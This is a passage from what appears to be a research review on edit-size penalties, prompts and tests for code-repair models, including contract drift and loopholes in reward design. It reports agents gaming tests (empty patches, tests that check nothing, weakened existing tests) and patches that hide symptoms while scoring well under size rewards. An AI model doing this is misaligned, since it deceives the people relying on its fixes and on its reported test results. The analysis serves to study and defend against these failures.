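| SWE-agent | 333 (+691%) | 303 (+42%) | 271 (+221%) | 255 (+462%) | 357 (+25%) |
| Moatless | 354 (+133%) | 310 (+22%) | 265 (+85%) | 252 (+67%) | 350 (+5%) |
| OpenHands | 359 (+127%) | 330 (+8%) | 276 (+100%) | 264 (+74%) | 363 (−3%) |

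RECAP cut the extra changes from 242.14% to 4.24% on average, and its effect on the number of solved issues ranged from 4 fewer to 24 more. The prompted Claude model solved 29 to 44 fewer issues per host, and AdaPatcher, PRepair and Atomizer solved 49 to 217 fewer. Atomizer, which splits mixed commits into separate changes, did worst, probably because the piece it extracted often lacked code that the fix needed.

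The abstract also reports gains of up to 42 issues, but those come from the mode that runs the tests. That mode keeps the refined patch only if it passes the benchmark's own tests, so it can never lose an issue that the host had solved. Its patches are also larger, at 18.55% above the developers'. A team without a complete set of tests should expect results closer to those in the table.

Refining breaks some patches and fixes others, even when the totals hardly change. Across the four hosts, RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 working patches, or about 7%, and turned 121 failing patches into working ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that bulky edits can cause failures, which would support the view that small edits help correctness. Another explanation is that the refiner, a capable model that sees the issue and the code, sometimes fixes a bug the host missed. Asking the same refiner to revise patches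 without shortening them would help separate these explanations.

Training a model to write short patches can reduce the number of issues it solves. With only a prompt, the untrained refiner solved an average of 293 issues per host. After supervised fine-tuning on short patches, it wrote smaller patches but solved 276. Preference training then raised the average to 332. Luo and colleagues say this stage taught the refiner restraint, but the rejected patches in the training pairs were longer than the developer's, so the pairs didn't directly penalize cutting too much. The benefit may come from the preferred patches, which were always real developers' fixes.

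Patch size can also be used to choose among finished patches, without rewriting them again. *Kozuchi Agent* makes eight attempts at each issue, runs every attempt's tests on every patch, and picks the patch with the best score, or the shortest one if scores are tied. Ties occurred on 304 of 495 issues, so length often decided which patch was chosen. The selector solved 376 issues, compared with 362 for a baseline order, but the tests and the tie-break both contributed to that gain.

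### Do the losses show that edit penalties fail?

The losses for PRepair and AdaPatcher are weak evidence against training models to make small edits. Both methods train fairly small models to repair single functions, but here they had to fix issues in whole codebases and were compared with hosts running models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Luo and colleagues also gave them the issue and the code without the host's patch, so they had to write a new fix. RECAP and the prompted Claude model started from a patch that often worked already.

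One would therefore expect a large drop in solved issues, whatever reward had trained these models. On SWE-agent's issues, PRepair's patches had 462% more changes than the developers', so even its tendency to make small edits transferred badly. The results do show that function-level repair models are poor replacements for a strong repository agent. Ke and colleagues list the function-level scope as a limitation of PRepair and leave larger tasks to future work.

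Measuring how an edit penalty affects task success on whole codebases would require training the same model twice on repository tasks, with and without the penalty, and comparing pass rates and patch sizes. Neither RECAP's evaluation nor the BoostAPR study, which included a size penalty in its learned reward, makes this comparison.

RECAP works with models that a team can't retrain, but it adds a model call for every patch, and its refiner still has to trade off patch size against correctness. Smaller refiners handled this trade-off less well. A 4-billion-parameter version gained 19 resolved issues on Agentless but lost 24 on Moatless.

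### What prompts achieve without training

A prompt is far easier to apply than a penalty or a refiner, so it is the natural baseline for both. The most favorable results come from Zhu and colleagues, whose one-clause request to preserve the original code reduced excess edit distance in all 50 model settings and raised the pass rate in 40 of them. Excess edit distance fell most for the models that over-edited most. It dropped from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, but only from 0.070 to 0.056 for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits. Some models became less accurate, including DeepSeek R1, whose pass rate fell from 82.0% to 78.2%.

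The average pass rate of five open-weight models also rose, from 78.8% to 82.8%, while their excess fell from 0.176 to 0.121. Zhu and colleagues then tried other wordings on Qwen3-14B. Telling it to locate the bug before fixing it gave the highest pass rate, 81.3%, against 79.0% for the plain request. It also cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.050. The higher pass rate fits the argument that locating the fault helps, but the gain is only about nine tasks out of 400.

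Ke and colleagues asked models to make minimal changes, and the results varied by model and language. In the table, a repair is minimal if it changes no more lines than the reference patch.

| Model | Language | Passes tests, plain prompt | Passes tests, minimal-edit prompt | Passing repairs that are minimal, plain prompt | Passing repairs that are minimal, minimal-edit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
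| GPT-4 | Python | 84.5% | 86.9% | 62% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | Verilog | 69.5% | 56.0% | 3% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Python | 90.7% | 92.2% | 49% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verilog | 56.7% | 68.0% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Python | 86.3% | 87.2% | 70% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Verilog | 57.4% | 57.1% | 64% | 67% |

On Verilog, the same instruction lowered GPT-4's score by 13.5 points and raised Gemini's by 11.4. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 could often write a working module from the description but couldn't find the fault in the existing one, so the instruction kept it from using its best method.

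Zhong and colleagues used a much longer instruction, which listed things to leave alone, such as control flow, names and the style of error handling. It made almost no difference overall for Olmo3 7B, which completed about 307 of the 1,881 Rust tasks with the instruction and 304 without it. Edits became slightly smaller on code from three of the five sources and larger on code from the other two. On Claude Haiku's code, edits grew from 0.45 to 0.52 on the normalized scale while the pass rate rose from 12.4% to 19.3%.

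The studies differ in several ways that could explain these results:

- **The tasks.** Zhu and colleagues planted bugs that one or two changed lines can fix, so an instruction to preserve code also points toward the right answer. The Rust tasks come from real pull requests and ask for new behavior, which the old code can't supply.
- **The models.** Most of the settings that Zhu and colleagues tested use frontier models, which follow such instructions well. Olmo3 7B failed to produce code that builds on about two thirds of the Rust tasks, and a request for small edits doesn't fix that.
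- **The starting point.** Zhu, Ke and Zhong and their colleagues gave models code that still needed a change. Luo and colleagues gave Claude a patch that had often solved the issue, so cutting it carried more risk and less chance of improvement.

In Luo and colleagues' leaderboard comparison, systems explicitly instructed to keep edits small wrote patches as large as those from systems without the instruction. This is weaker evidence against prompting, because developers may add the instruction when their system over-edits.

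*Precise Debugging Benchmark* shows that models over-edit even when the prompt asks for minimal edits. The most precise model in its main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an edit precision of only 71.8%, so more than a quarter of its edited lines were unnecessary. Letting models retry after failed tests, or work as agents, raised their pass rates but not their precision. Claude Code, an agent with access to the tests, had a precision of about 50%.

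When researchers compared prompting with edit-penalty training on the same model, training had the larger effect. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the prompt raised the share of Verilog tasks with a passing, minimal repair by 1.3 points, while EA-GRPO raised it by 31.4 points. For Olmo3 7B on Qwen3.5's code, the strict prompt lowered normalized edit size by 0.01, while CROCODIL training lowered it by 0.34. Both models are small and responded little to prompts. No published work compares prompting with an edit penalty on the frontier models, where a single prompt clause already removes about a third of the excess editing.

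## Small patches that change behavior outside the task

An edit penalty discourages large changes to the text, but a small patch can still change how the program behaves outside the task. If no test covers that behavior, the patch gets the full test reward and a good size score. It can even get a higher reward than the reference patch.

### Defining behavior outside the task

A code-editing task requires making the requested change and leaving everything else the same. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), a study of the programs that grade AI agents on app and browser tasks, calls these requirements the postcondition and the frame condition.

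When a task has a reference patch, the frame condition can be stated fairly precisely. If the starting code and the reference version behave the same way on an input, the task doesn't concern that input, and the model's version should behave that way too. Behavior here includes what the code returns, its side effects (such as writing a file) and whether it modifies its inputs. Zhu and colleagues call unrequested changes of this kind contract drift. The comparison is imperfect because task descriptions leave some choices open, and a valid fix may make a different choice from the reference.

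Edit distance doesn't limit how much behavior a patch changes. Editing one token can change a value that every call uses, and adding a hundred tokens has no effect if they sit in a branch that never runs. The function-level benchmarks rely on this, since half of the planted bugs in Zhu and colleagues' tasks can each be undone by editing one token. One type of bug deletes a four-token call to `.copy()`, so the function may modify data that its caller still needs. Only two of the benchmark's 568 planted bugs are of this type, perhaps because few of the functions call `.copy()`. Another possible reason is that the benchmark keeps a broken program only if its tests fail, and tests that check only the return value could miss a modified input.

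### A timeout in a shared helper

In a hypothetical example, a report job uses a shared helper that gives up on a request after 30 seconds. The report has grown, and the job now times out.

```python
def fetch(url, timeout=30):
    return client.get(url, timeout=timeout)

def build_report(day):
    rows = fetch(REPORT_URL + day)
    ...
```

Patch A changes the helper's default timeout from 30 to 300 seconds. Patch B, the reference, leaves the helper alone and adds `timeout=300` to the one call in `build_report`. Both patches fix the report, but Patch A also changes the limit for 40 other callers that rely on the default. If a server hangs, a web page that calls `fetch` could wait five minutes under Patch A instead of 30 seconds, and a job that tries three times could wait 15 minutes instead of 90 seconds.

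Suppose the scored code has 80 tokens and includes both functions, and the tests cover only the report. Patch A replaces one token, so its distance from the starting code is 1/80, or 0.0125. Patch B inserts four tokens (a comma, a name, an equals sign and a number), so its distance is 4/84, or 0.048. Under the subtracted penalty, Patch A's reward is 0.1 − (0.0125 − 0.048), or about 0.135, and Patch B's is 0.1.

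Under the multiplied reward, Patch A changes one character on one line, which gives a size of (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4. Patch B adds 13 characters to one line, which gives a size of 14 × 2 = 28. The similarity scores are 1 / (1 + 0.33 × 4/28) for Patch A and 1 / 1.33 for Patch B.

| Measure | Patch A (new default) | Patch B (one call) |
|---|---|---|
| Token edit distance | 1 | 4 |
| Line edit distance | 1 | 1 |
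| Reward with a subtracted penalty | 0.135 | 0.10 |
| Reward with multiplied scores | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Callers with a new time limit | 41 | 1 |

The two patches have the same line count, so the gated reward from Ke and colleagues would treat them alike. The other two rewards favor Patch A. If four rollouts in a group of eight write Patch A and four write Patch B, GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives Patch A an advantage of +1 and Patch B one of −1, the same values as if every copy of Patch B had failed its tests. With the subtracted penalty and no division, the advantages are only about +0.018 and −0.018, but they still favor Patch A.

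This outcome can occur without a bug in the reward's code, unlike the case in which a model learned to write failing code. Limiting a change to one caller often takes more text than changing the definition that all callers share, so a size penalty can favor the wider change. An instruction against such changes might help. Zhu and colleagues' evaluation prompt forbids changes to default arguments, which would rule out Patch A, but no term in their reward enforces this rule.

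### Contract drift and other kinds of over-editing

To see how models over-edit, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 define five categories and then label passing repairs with them. A repair can have several labels.

- **Defensive generalization** adds broad validation, checks or fallbacks. In one task, the fix was to correct a check on numeric data. GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing, separate handling for strings, lists and single values, and new plot labels.
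- **Data-flow rewrite** solves the task again instead of patching it. DeepSeek V3.2 had to fix a check for empty input in a function that counts fruit, and it replaced the counting code with its own dictionaries and loops.
- **Contract drift** changes outputs, side effects or mutation. One function recorded processor measurements as separate lines in a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but held the measurements in memory and wrote them as a single JSON array.
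- **Feature accretion** adds extras such as plotting or reporting. DeepSeek V3.2 had to correct a sample count and an index, and it also added a legend, a grid, a theoretical curve and lines for the mean and standard deviation.
- **Dependency fallback** adds backup resources or hardcoded data. GPT-5.5 had to correct a word count, and it added a built-in list of common words to skip, among other changes.

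The change in the contract drift example could easily break other software. A program that reads the measurements line by line would fail on the new format, and a crash partway through would lose every measurement the function had not yet written.

The labels cover all 8,195 passing repairs from the five leading models. The table shows the percentage of repairs with each label, grouped by excess edit distance.

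| Excess edit distance | Number of repairs | Contract drift | Defensive generalization | Data-flow rewrite | Feature accretion | Dependency fallback | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 17.9 | 13.8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 64.8 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 2,083 | 29.3 | 34.4 | 11.4 | 19.3 | 0.1 | 29.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1,506 | 32.9 | 49.1 | 37.1 | 24.5 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
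| 0.5 or more | 530 | 36.4 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Larger repairs had contract drift more often, which is an argument for an edit penalty. An estimated 1,600 of the repairs (19%) had contract drift, compared with about 7% of those with an excess of 0.1 or less.

Small repairs can still show contract drift. It was the most common label among repairs with an excess above 0 and up to 0.1, ahead of defensive generalization. Its rate rose quickly at small sizes and then leveled off, while the rates for defensive generalization and data-flow rewrites kept climbing. Edit distance is therefore a weaker signal of drift than of wholesale rewriting. About 57% of the repairs with contract drift had an excess of 0.3 or less, so they would score at least as high as a failed repair even after the penalty is subtracted.

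The 1.6% rate is probably a poor guide to alternative fixes that are as short as the reference, because many repairs in that group are likely exact reversals of the planted bug, and an exact reversal can't drift. Patch A is also in that group because its excess is negative.

Contract drift was also the hardest category to label consistently. When five models labeled the same 500 repairs, its Fleiss' κ was 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with at least 0.66 for the other four categories. GPT-5.5 was much more consistent with itself, with a κ of at least 0.82 in every category when it relabeled the 530 largest repairs. The exact rates therefore depend partly on what one model counts as part of a contract. The labels also come from reading diffs, not from running the code, and a longer diff has more places to find a change, which may explain some of the trend with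 size.

All of these repairs came from off-the-shelf models. Training against a size penalty could weaken the link between size and drift, because the penalty would favor small patches whether or not they drift. Zhu and colleagues didn't report contract drift for the models they trained.

Some unrequested changes are improvements. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes a manual check of patches that fixed every planted bug but made extra edits. Of these, 66.8% changed correct code, while 1.9% fixed a real bug that the reference solution had missed. An edit penalty lowers the reward for both kinds of patch.

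### Changes that the distance leaves out

The rewards above compute distance on a limited piece of text, usually one function without its comments. Zhong and colleagues also count any helper functions and data types that the model adds, so new code still counts if the model moves it into a helper. An agent working in a whole codebase can make many changes that these distances would miss. The table lists possible examples for the slow report.

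| Change | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Deleting a comment that tells a type checker to skip a line | Running the type checker |
| Code outside the scored function | Raising a global time limit in another file | Tests of other features, or a diff of the whole codebase |
| Commands | Changing the database server's own time limit | Comparing the server's settings before and after |
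| Installed packages | Installing a version of the network library that has no time limit | Comparing the lists of installed versions |
| Data | Deleting old records so that the report finishes sooner | Comparing the database before and after |

These behaviors are possible, but no one has reported them in a policy trained with an edit penalty. Even comments can matter, because some tools read them. In Go, for example, a comment at the top of a file can control whether the compiler includes that file.

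Where the trainer runs the tests affects whether an agent can earn a reward for running commands, installing packages or changing data. If the trainer applies the final diff to a fresh copy of the project, a fix that depends on a package the agent installed fails because the copy lacks that package. If it runs the tests in the agent's own environment, the same fix passes with a very small diff or none. A fresh copy doesn't undo changes to a shared database or an outside service.

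Comparing the system's state before and after a run would catch more of these changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* examines checkers for tasks where an agent's actions change records, so measuring code size would not help there. One of the study's tests is to repeat the last write of a correct solution and see whether the checker still accepts the result.

### Dense code and suppressed symptoms

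A policy can also make a patch smaller by writing denser code. Under Zhong and colleagues' size formula, 60 new characters have a size of 61 × 4 = 244 on three lines, but 61 × 2 = 122 on one line. If the developer's edit has a size of 122, putting the same characters on one line raises the similarity score from 0.60 to 0.75. Zhong and colleagues' formatter undoes simple packing, such as several statements on one line, but it leaves a nested expression on one line if it fits.

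Shorter code can also behave differently. Suppose a task asks `fetch` to use 30 seconds when a caller passes no time limit. The plain version takes eight tokens on two lines:

```python
if timeout is None:
    timeout = 30
```

The patch `timeout = timeout or 30` adds only five tokens on one line. But Python treats 0 as false, so a caller that passes 0 to avoid waiting would now wait up to 30 seconds. If no test uses a timeout of 0, any penalty on added tokens or lines favors this patch over a longer, correct one.

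No study cited here reports that an edit penalty made a policy write denser code. The closest evidence is that shorter patches aren't always simpler. Luo and colleagues' RECAP tool reduced the number of edited files and the number of paths through the code for all four systems they tested, but it had a mixed effect on Halstead time, an estimate of how long code takes to write based on its operators and operands. This evidence is indirect because RECAP's training doesn't include an edit penalty. In Zhu and colleagues' training runs, the edit penalty reduced added cognitive complexity as well as edit distance. This is mild evidence that the penalty doesn't make code denser, although the complexity score doesn't count long formulas.

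A small patch can also hide a failure without fixing its cause. Even Patch B may do this if the report is slow because of a badly written database query. Suppose the proper fix adds 20 tokens to the query, so its distance from the 80-token starting code is 20/100, or 0.2. With this fix as the reference, it earns 0.1 under the subtracted penalty. Patch A, which changes one token and leaves the query slow, earns about 0.29 if the tests check only that the report finishes. The reward gap in favor of a short workaround grows with the length of the real fix.

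For *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark of real bugs in robot software, researchers wrote one counterfeit patch for each of 11 bugs. Each patch stops the failure from showing but leaves the defect in place, for example by making a callback do nothing or by handling only the value that triggered the fault. Luo and colleagues' instructions for turning concise patches into bulky ones include a similar pattern, catching an error in the calling code instead of fixing its source, so hiding a symptom isn't always the shorter option. In both projects, researchers designed the patches or asked a model for them, so the examples don't show how often a trained policy would hide symptoms.

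Off-the-shelf agents do pass with weak fixes. *TensorBench* (2026) tests coding agents on a software framework for numerical computing and audits 1,393 runs. Agents could pass by submitting an empty patch, adding tests that check nothing, or weakening existing tests. The problem was worst for Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1, so their pass rates of 22.1% and 31.7% are loose upper limits on the share of tasks they actually completed. Protecting the test files and giving unchanged code a reward of 0, as described earlier, would address the weakened tests and the empty patches.

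The closest example from a policy trained with an edit penalty is the failed rename in Zhong and colleagues' study. The model also made an unrelated change there, but the patch didn't pass its tests.

### What regression tests add

A regression test checks that a patch hasn't broken something that worked before. In the timeout example, tests for the other 40 callers could turn Patch A from the best patch into a failure. How much these tests help depends on how the reward uses them.

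Suppose the suite has one old test for each of the 40 callers, and one of them fails after Patch A. With the subtracted penalty, this failure reduces Patch A's reward from 0.135 to −0.2. The gated reward gives it 0. Under the multiplied reward, old tests make up 0.4 of the execution score, so the failure lowers that score only from 1 to 0.99. Patch A then earns 0.945, still above Patch B's 0.75, and keeps the higher reward until 22 of the 40 tests fail.

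If a reward gives partial credit on old tests, a size bonus can make up for the credit a patch loses by breaking existing behavior. One remedy is to give the bonus only to patches that pass every old test. A trainer would need to drop unreliable tests first, since a test that fails at random would deny the bonus to good patches.

The old tests must also be able to detect the change. Tests for functions like `fetch` often replace the network with a stand-in that answers immediately, so they pass whether the limit is 30 seconds or 300. A useful test would check the limit that `fetch` passes to the network library, or use a fake server that never answers. Test coverage wouldn't reveal this gap, because every test that calls `fetch` runs the changed code.

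Another option is to run the starting code, the reference version and the model's version on many generated inputs and look for the differences that define contract drift. This requires a reference patch and a way to record side effects. It can flag a valid fix that differs from the reference where the task description leaves the choice open.

### How often tests miss unrequested changes

Tests in many code-editing benchmarks check little beyond whether the requested change was made. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) audited two of these benchmarks, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench. CanItEdit has 105 handwritten Python problems from Cassano and colleagues. EDIT-Bench has 108 problems, mostly in Python, drawn from developers' everyday requests in a code editor.

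| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median tests per problem | 13 | 4 |
| Median share of the file's statements that the tests run | 100% | 40% |

The tests ran less than 75% of the edited lines on 39 of the 91 EDIT-Bench problems where this could be measured. In 59% of those 39 test suites, an unrequested change outside the edited region would go undetected. In one problem, the task is to add dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a patch that adds them correctly but also changes the size of the network's filters still passes.

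Most of the low coverage was deliberate. In 35 of the 39 cases, the tests inspected the source text, checked only the final result or replaced much of the program with stand-ins. These methods can confirm that a change happened, but not that the rest of the program still works.

The 59% figure is an estimate, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged what each suite would detect, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur checked by hand only the cases it labeled truly inadequate. They say it would be better to plant changes outside the edited region and rerun the tests. They also recommend that benchmarks include regression tests and confirm that each suite fails before the correct edit and passes after it. That check shows only that the tests detect the requested change.

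*Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports more reassuring results for small repairs. It submitted 216 passing patches that differed from the reference solution to LeetCode's official judge, which runs hidden tests. The judge rejected only four (1.85%). Those four were less targeted, with an average edit precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted patches. This is further evidence that larger rewrites carry more risk, but four patches are too few to measure the relationship well.

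Those tasks also give a patch little else to disrupt, because a competition problem usually asks for one answer from one input and involves few other callers, files or services. The benchmark checks that the tests catch each planted bug, but catching a new mistake in a model's patch may need a different test. For this reason, the developers added an optional step that avoids planting bugs in lines the tests never run and can generate more tests.

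Weak tests seem to be a bigger problem in whole codebases. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of how researchers judge repairs, describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, about 20%. The rejected patches include both incomplete fixes and fixes that break something else, so this figure doesn't measure contract drift alone.

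Stronger tests can also reject valid patches. Before running that evaluation, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behavior of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found similar faults in EDIT-Bench, where one test required an exact piece of error-logging code and rejected a solution that used Python's recommended method. In training, a test like that rewards matching the reference, because it fails correct alternatives.

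Before training starts, a trainer can check whether the tests are too weak or too strict. To find weak tests, the trainer can add an unrequested change to each reference patch, such as a new default value in a shared function, and see whether the reward falls. The change has to alter behavior, or a passing result doesn't show that the tests are weak. To find overly strict tests, the trainer can submit correct fixes that differ from the reference and see whether the tests reject them. *RoboBugBench* does both by pairing its 11 counterfeit patches with five correct alternative fixes. Handwritten changes like these measure the quality of the tests, but not how often a policy would make such changes by itself.
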